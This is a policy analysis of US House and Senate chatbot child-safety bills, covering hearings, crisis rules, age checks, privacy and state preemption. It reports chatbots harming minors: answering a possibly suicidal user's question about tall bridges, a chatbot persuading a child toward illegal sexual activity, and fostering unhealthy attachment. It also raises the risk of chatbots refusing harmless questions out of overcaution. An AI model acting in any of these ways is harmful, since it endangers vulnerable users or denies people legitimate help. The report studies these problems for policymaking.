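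The new wording on sexual content is no longer limited to images. It could cover a chatbot that tries to persuade a child to take part in illegal sexual activity, but it still does not clearly cover written romantic or sexual role-play.

The package also has new protections against constitutional challenges. Officials could not enforce it on the basis of anyone's viewpoint, and only the federal district court in Washington, DC, could hear such challenges. If a court struck down one provision, the rest would stand.

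### A lost job and a question about bridges

At the November hearing, Wei gave an example of a message that chatbots can misread. A user said they had just lost their job and asked which bridges in New York City were taller than 25 metres. The chatbot expressed sympathy about the job loss and named the Brooklyn Bridge and the George Washington Bridge.

Suppose the user is 16, has lost a weekend job, and is using a chatbot whose maker knows the user's age. The duties in either bill would apply as follows:

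- **AI disclosure:** only if this is the user's first interaction with the chatbot.
- **Crisis resources:** probably not, because the message doesn't mention suicide. A regulator could argue that the question was really about suicide, but neither bill covers hints or warning signs.
- **Licence claims:** no, unless the chatbot also claims to be a therapist.
- **Break:** only after three hours of continuous conversation.
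- **Content policies:** no, because suicide is not among the listed subjects.

The chatbot could therefore name the bridges without breaking any of these rules. Even if the crisis rule applied, the company could comply by showing a hotline number above the list of bridges. The company would have no duties toward a user aged 17 or over.

Representative Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat and paediatrician, returned to this example at the hearing. She pointed out that the user was "not technically asking about suicides", so an algorithm might not detect the danger. Zuromski and her co-authors found in 2026 that newer models still do poorly with indirect signs.

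The narrower rule is defensible because companies can tell when a user has mentioned suicide, and a regulator can check whether they responded. Writing a rule for every innocent-looking question that might conceal a crisis is much harder, and a company afraid of penalties might make its chatbot refuse harmless questions, such as a tourist's question about bridges. But Congress could require companies to have a crisis protocol and test it against indirect messages without prescribing the answer to each one. Neither bill even requires companies to disclose their protocols, which Wei had asked for.

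### Would the notices work?

King, who has studied disclosures, warned members that "slapping a disclosure on a chatbot interface" would not solve the problem. Companies already post small warnings, she said, and people don't notice them, don't read them or don't take them to heart. She wanted companies to redesign their products to support users' wellbeing instead of prolonging conversations.

Wei doubted that disclosure would help people with some kinds of delusion. Users may come to believe that they have special powers, that a chatbot loves them, or that AI is a god. Someone who worships an AI already knows that it isn't human. Many lonely teenagers also know that a companion is software and can still depend on it.

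These are good reasons not to rely on notices, but they don't justify leaving them out. Wei also told Guthrie that without disclosure, people would find it very hard to tell a chatbot from a human. Torous thought a reminder was easy to provide and worth having until companies developed something better. He suggested leaving it on the screen throughout the conversation, which is much more than Houchin's bill would require.

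Schrier had a similar objection to hotline prompts. A child who trusts and feels comfortable with a chatbot is unlikely to stop and call a stranger on 988, she said. Her view has some support from the study of adults that Zuromski's team described, in which nobody reported calling a line the chatbot had suggested. Wei considered a prompt the minimum and said that some people wanted a human to step in when the risk was high. A prompt is easy to add and may help someone, but it is a weak safeguard on its own.

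### How would a company know who is a child?

Guthrie told the December hearing that "age verification is needed first and foremost". Under his plan, other protections would follow once a company knew a user's age. The House passed such protections for chatbots in the KIDS Act, but the bill requires age verification only for websites on which more than a third of the material is sexual material harmful to minors.

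Wei had heard from a colleague in adolescent medicine that most age checks were unreliable, and that the reliable ones needed biometric data such as face scans, which means collecting more sensitive information from children. Mullin worried that the SAFE BOTs Act could not be effective unless companies collected such data. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said in December that some age-check methods work less well for people who are not white.

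Torous made a more basic objection, that age checks put "a wall around something that we're terrified of" without making it any safer. He would accept the checks if they were safe and ethical, but he wanted to know why chatbots respond badly to children. His objection is strongest against bans on minors, since a child who gets past the check may have no other protection.

King preferred an approach that California had adopted, in which a parent sets the child's age on a phone or tablet and the device passes it to apps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who used to run an app company, argued for the same approach in December. He said that if a hundred apps each check a user's age, they create a hundred stores of private data for criminals to steal, whereas Apple or Google could check it once.

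*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, develops this idea. Ambrose opposes age checks for all users because they create privacy risks and inconvenience adults. He proposes instead that Congress require every operating system to offer an optional "child flag" that parents could switch on. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child from that content.

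Ambrose claims that this would solve the safety concerns without creating new privacy concerns. The privacy claim is more convincing than the safety claim, because a flag does not protect children whose parents never set it or who borrow an adult's phone. It also cannot make a chatbot respond better to a child in distress.

Still, a flag would suit Houchin's rules well, because a company that received one would know the user was a minor without asking for a face scan or identity document. Neither the SAFE BOTs Act nor the KIDS Act requires operating systems to send chatbots such a flag.

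ITIF would probably not support the rest of the bill. Ambrose advises lawmakers against relying on warning labels or regulating time limits, though the report supports more research, standards for AI that offers professional services, and rules for conversations about suicide.

### From the hearing to the House vote

The subcommittee held its markup on 11 December 2025, nine days after the hearing. On 3 March 2026, Guthrie introduced the KIDS Act, which combined the chatbot bills with measures on social media, video games and pornography.

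The full committee approved it that month, 28 to 24, with every Democrat opposed. Talks between the parties had broken down, largely over preemption and the lack of a duty of care. "The absence of bipartisan consensus cannot be an excuse for inaction," Guthrie said, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. Pallone replied that the bills would leave children "less safe online than they are today".

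By 22 June the two men had agreed on a new text. Republicans accepted stronger state laws and, for chatbots, the stricter test of what a company should know, but it still contained no duty of care. Bernard suggests that Guthrie may have wanted Democratic votes in case lobbying by technology companies lost him some Republican votes.

The House passed the package on 29 June by 267 votes to 117. Leaders had used a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, so the package needed 256 votes.

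The bill would ordinarily need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. EDUCAUSE's *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* described its prospects there as uncertain, and the Senate had still not acted on it in August. It is unclear whether senators took it up in the autumn. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

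## The Democratic case: privacy law, state authority and a stronger regulator

Democrats mostly accepted the idea of telling children that a chatbot is not a person, but they argued that notices don't address the cause of the harm, which is that companies profit from long and personal conversations. They wanted Congress to pass a privacy law, leave states free to regulate AI, and give federal agencies the staff and authority to enforce the rules. The June 2026 version of the KIDS Act included part of the privacy law they wanted and most of the freedom they sought for states.

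### Why a chatbot's user has less privacy than a patient

A 15-year-old who tells a psychiatrist about suicidal thoughts has legal protection that she lacks if she tells ChatGPT. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts what doctors, hospitals and insurers can do with patients' records. King confirmed to Diana DeGette of Colorado that the law does not cover a company merely because people tell its chatbot about their health. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Pallone (2025) warned that many users wrongly believe their chats are private.

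Where HIPAA does not apply, people depend largely on a company's own promises. The FTC can punish a company that breaks them. King cited its cases against the counselling service BetterHelp, the prescription discount service GoodRx and the fertility app Flo Health, which the FTC brought after the companies had already disclosed health data to others.

King had studied the privacy policies of six developers, only one of which said explicitly that it tried to remove identifying details from chats before training on them. But the developers left business customers' chats out of training, which suggests they could leave out children's chats too.

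She also expected companies to use chats for advertising. She told Lizzie Fletcher of Texas that someone who asks a chatbot which jeans would look best might get a recommendation an advertiser had paid for. The same conversation could reveal that a girl is unhappy with her weight. This was still a forecast in November 2025. King wrote that Microsoft and Google were considering how to use chat data in their advertising businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic had pledged not to use it to profile consumers.

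COPPA requires a parent's consent only for children under 13, so it covered neither Sewell Setzer, who was 14, nor Adam Raine, who was 16.

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York said investors had put huge sums into AI on the promise of future profits, and that the pressure to deliver those profits led companies to tolerate users' unhealthy attachments to chatbots, which they could mine for data. King agreed that business models affect companies' privacy policies, but nobody at the hearing produced evidence that a company had weakened a safeguard to please investors.

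The link between privacy and safety is the weakest part of the Democratic case. A privacy law could stop a company from profiting from what a child confides in a chatbot, but the chatbot could still give the child a dangerous answer. A company funded by subscriptions also has reasons to keep users attached, even if it sells no advertising.

### How far should a privacy law go?

King's main remedy was data minimisation, which means collecting only the data a company needs for a particular purpose. She wanted developers to disclose where their training data came from and to remove personal information from it. She also wanted them to drop, by default, whole conversations about sensitive subjects such as health, and to stop opting users into training automatically.

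She also suggested limits on the length and frequency of chats, and regular safety reports. California already required some companies to report how often they referred users to crisis services. King thought Congress should go further and have companies record users' own experiences of harm in standard categories, then publish the results. Vetted researchers would get access to training data so they could check the companies' work.

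These ideas partly conflict. Researchers need records of real conversations to learn how chatbots treat children in a crisis, and strict data minimisation would leave fewer to study. Congress could let companies keep records for safety research while banning their use in advertising, but it would have to write that exception into the law.

Kathy Castor of Florida wanted to build on COPPA and asked the witnesses what age it should cover. Torous said 13 was too young, 16 was better, and 17 or 18 might be even better, because teenagers' brains are still developing. This was a psychiatrist's judgement about adolescence in general, since nobody had studied the right age for chatbots.

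Castor also asked about the right COPPA gives parents to review and delete a child's data. King said she had found it difficult to review the data of her own 12-year-old. Wei doubted that a company could really delete a conversation after training a model on it. If she is right, keeping children's chats out of training is much safer than promising to remove them later.

The U.S. House of Representatives included an update known as COPPA 2.0 in the June version of the KIDS Act. The update would protect everyone under 18 and ban advertising that uses their personal data to target them. Companies could not collect more data than a service requires or keep it longer than reasonably necessary. Parents would control the data of children under 14, while older teenagers would control their own. This partly addresses a concern Pallone raised in December, that teenagers with abusive parents are less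 safe if those parents can see everything they do online.

COPPA 2.0 has no specific rule on AI training. A company could argue that training improves the service the child asked for, and a regulator could reply that a chatbot can answer a child's question without saving the conversation for a future model. King's ban on automatic opt-in would settle this dispute.

COPPA 2.0 is also not the general privacy law that Pallone wanted. He complained on 2 December that none of the 19 bills before the subcommittee was such a law. Adults would still depend on state privacy laws, which 20 states had passed by the time King testified.

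### Who would enforce the rules?

Nearly every bill relied on the FTC. According to Hendrix's transcript, Mullin asked in December who would do the work, saying the agency's chairman had offered staff buyouts and boasted of wanting the smallest workforce in ten years. He and Pallone also demanded a bipartisan commission, after President Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. They called the removals unlawful, a question then before the Supreme Court.

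For chatbots, the complaint about staffing is more convincing than the one about party balance. A commission without Democrats still ordered the 6(b) inquiry, but the FTC needs staff to read a company's records and prove that it should have known a user was 14. The June bill would add to their work by having the FTC write advice on chatbots, run a public registry of data brokers and produce several reports. State attorneys general could also enforce the law, which would help if the FTC was short of staff or unwilling to act.

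Yvette Clarke of New York, the senior Democrat on the oversight subcommittee, made a similar argument about federal agencies generally in her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2025). She said Congress must "refuse to simply take companies at their word".

Torous, who had served on the FDA's digital health advisory committee, told DeGette that the agency must fit therapy chatbots into rules designed for medical devices such as contact lenses. He said the FDA had proposed overseeing software throughout its life but dropped the plan because Congress had not given it the authority. Companies can also avoid FDA oversight altogether by claiming that a chatbot reduces "stress" instead of anxiety. The KIDS Act would not expand the FDA's authority or prevent companies from avoiding oversight this way.

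Pallone also asked about cuts to the National Institutes of Health. Torous said the cuts had made research on chatbots harder, and that he knew colleagues who no longer wanted careers in it. The four-year study in the KIDS Act would depend on the same agency.

### One national standard or fifty?

In November, Democrats attacked Republicans most sharply over the state AI moratorium, a proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The committee's Republican majority had approved it earlier in 2025 as part of a budget bill, but it did not become law.

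Lori Trahan of Massachusetts said she could not reconcile the hearing with Republican leaders' reported attempt to put the moratorium into the annual defence bill. According to Rev's transcript, she told them to say "in public, what you are clearly pushing in private". No Republican answered her at the hearing.

Her charge was partly fair, because a moratorium would have stopped states from acting on chatbots when Congress had passed no chatbot law. But people can worry about children and still prefer one national rule, and Fletcher herself agreed that a federal framework was the right way to avoid a patchwork of state laws. She objected to blocking the states for a decade because Congress "can't get it together".

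In December, Lekas, of the software trade group, argued for a national rule, saying that the internet has no state borders and that different state laws confuse both companies and families. He wanted a strong federal law that would preempt state laws and give every American child the same protection. Although he disagreed with the Democrats about state authority, he shared their support for data minimisation and a ban on targeting advertising at children based on their online behaviour.

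The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on COPPA KOSA Markup* (2026) likewise supported the substance of two of the main children's bills but asked for a single standard. Both groups represent businesses that would save money by following one set of rules. Torous, who had no such interest, also said that state rules on AI and mental health had been less effective because they were a patchwork.

A single federal standard may be weak, and preemption would make it the most that states could require rather than a minimum they could exceed. Houchin's rules are modest. Pallone also described the states as laboratories whose laws Congress often studies before writing its own. The three-hour break in Houchin's bill may be an example, since California had adopted the same interval two months earlier.

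States do not always choose the stricter course, though. StateScoop noted that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with further safeguards in October 2025. It also quoted Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who said attaching a moratorium to a children's safety package would be "tremendously ill advised" because states were still working out which measures were both useful and constitutional.

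PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* (2026) reported in March that the White House and House leaders, having failed twice, hoped to add preemption of state AI laws to the children's package. POLITICO's *Kids safety package wins House approval* reported that the June compromise left that language out but that Senate Republicans were expected to take it up.

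### What would survive of California's law?

Newsom signed SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), five weeks before the November hearing. The law applies to chatbots that can sustain a relationship across several conversations, so it may cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as those sold as companions.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes the California law's main duties. Companies must have and publish procedures to stop their chatbots from producing content about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They must direct users at risk to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and suggest a break every three hours. Annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention begin on 1 July 2027, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. People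 injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained while the bill was pending.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7757* (2026), the March version of the KIDS Act, would have overridden any state law that "conflicts with" its chatbot rules. It exempted several kinds of state law, including product liability and general consumer protection. The June version also overrides conflicting laws, but adds that states may give minors greater protection.

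The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains how courts usually identify a conflict. Either a company cannot obey both laws at once, or the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. On that test, the likely results are as follows:

| California's rule | Nearest rule in the KIDS Act | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminder every three hours | Break advice after three continuous hours | Survives | Survives |
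| Published procedures to prevent content about suicide and self-harm | Hotline details when a minor raises suicide | Probably survives | Survives |
| Annual reports on crisis referrals | None | Probably survives | Survives |
| Injured users can sue | Enforcement by the FTC and states | Open to challenge | Probably survives |

A company can easily show a hotline number and publish its procedures, so most of the law would probably have survived even in March. The uncertainty came from the second half of the test, under which a company could have argued that Congress had deliberately chosen lighter duties and public enforcement, and that the private lawsuits California allows interfered with that choice. The exceptions might not have helped, because SB 243 is a chatbot law rather than a general consumer law.

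The June wording makes that argument much harder to make. It does not explicitly mention a right to sue, but a rule plausibly protects minors more if families can enforce it. California's protections for adults should also remain in force, since the federal chatbot rules cover only users under 17 and are unlikely to conflict with them.

### Why Pallone opposed one version and backed the next

At the earlier subcommittee markup, Pallone said the children's bills would "put a ceiling" on safety and privacy by stopping states from doing more. He repeated the objection in March. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Pallone (2026) also argued that the new wording could endanger parents' lawsuits and that companies would escape by claiming not to know which users were children. He regretted that the package left out his bill to ban data brokers from selling children's data.

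Pallone's warning about lawsuits applied more strongly to other parts of the package than to chatbots. The March text barred states from regulating some messaging controls and video game safeguards at all, but its chatbot section overrode only conflicting laws and expressly preserved product liability claims like those against OpenAI. In May, State Attorneys General (2026) also objected to the bill, complaining that it would override conflicting state laws on every subject it covered, including chatbots, when many of their states had already passed laws against the same harms.

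By June he had won changes on most of these points, including state laws and the test of what a company should know. The package also extended privacy protections to 17-year-olds. Data brokers that sell minors' data would have to register and pay a fee but could keep selling it.

In *Pallone Floor Remarks in Support of the KIDS Act*, Pallone (2026) called the new version "a floor, not the ceiling". He said its drafters intended to let existing lawsuits against chatbot companies continue and to leave states free to impose a duty of care. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*, the Center for Democracy & Technology considered the new preemption clause "appropriately narrow".

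This was a good trade for Democrats who cared most about state authority. They gave up a federal duty of care, but California or any other state could create one.

### The Senate's objection

That concession did not satisfy the senators who had fought longest for a duty of care, a general obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, who sponsor the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), disagreed with the House's decision to remove the duty from its own version, which is part of the KIDS Act. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reported on the day of the House vote that key senators saw little chance the package would advance as written.

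According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate bill would require platforms to "exercise reasonable care" when they design features, to prevent and reduce certain harms to minors, while the House bill would require them to have reasonable policies that "address" specified harms. Companies invent new features faster than Congress passes laws, and under the Senate's wording a court could ask whether a company had been careless in designing a feature even if no rule mentioned that feature.

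House negotiators feared that such a duty would lead to censorship. A platform legally required to prevent eating disorders might delete honest discussions of them to avoid a penalty. Guthrie said in December that the committee had rewritten KOSA to address concerns from both parties and to survive a legal challenge.

Supporters can reply that the Senate's duty concerns design, not speech. That distinction is fairly clear for social media, where a limit on endless scrolling removes no posts, but less clear for chatbots, whose main feature is what they write. A rule against guilt-inducing farewells, for example, regulates design but also restricts particular words. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies.

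Restoring the duty of care to the House bill might not help many chatbot users. The bill's KOSA section covers platforms whose primary purpose is sharing content made by users, and where users can find and follow one another. ChatGPT is not such a platform, though Character.AI might be, because people share the characters they invent there. Congress would have to add a duty of care to the chatbot section to impose one on general-purpose chatbots.

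In the Senate, John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, have proposed a separate chatbot bill, the *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026). It would require child safety by design, parental settings and independent audits, and would ban advertising targeted at children and the sale or sharing of their personal information. Although it has a Republican sponsor, the bill is closer to what King and the House Democrats wanted than Houchin's rules are.

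The GUARD Act, which Blumenthal and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. It would protect children whom the age checks identified as minors, but it is open to Torous's objection that restricting access does nothing to make the product itself safer. Both Senate bills face the same January deadline as the KIDS Act.
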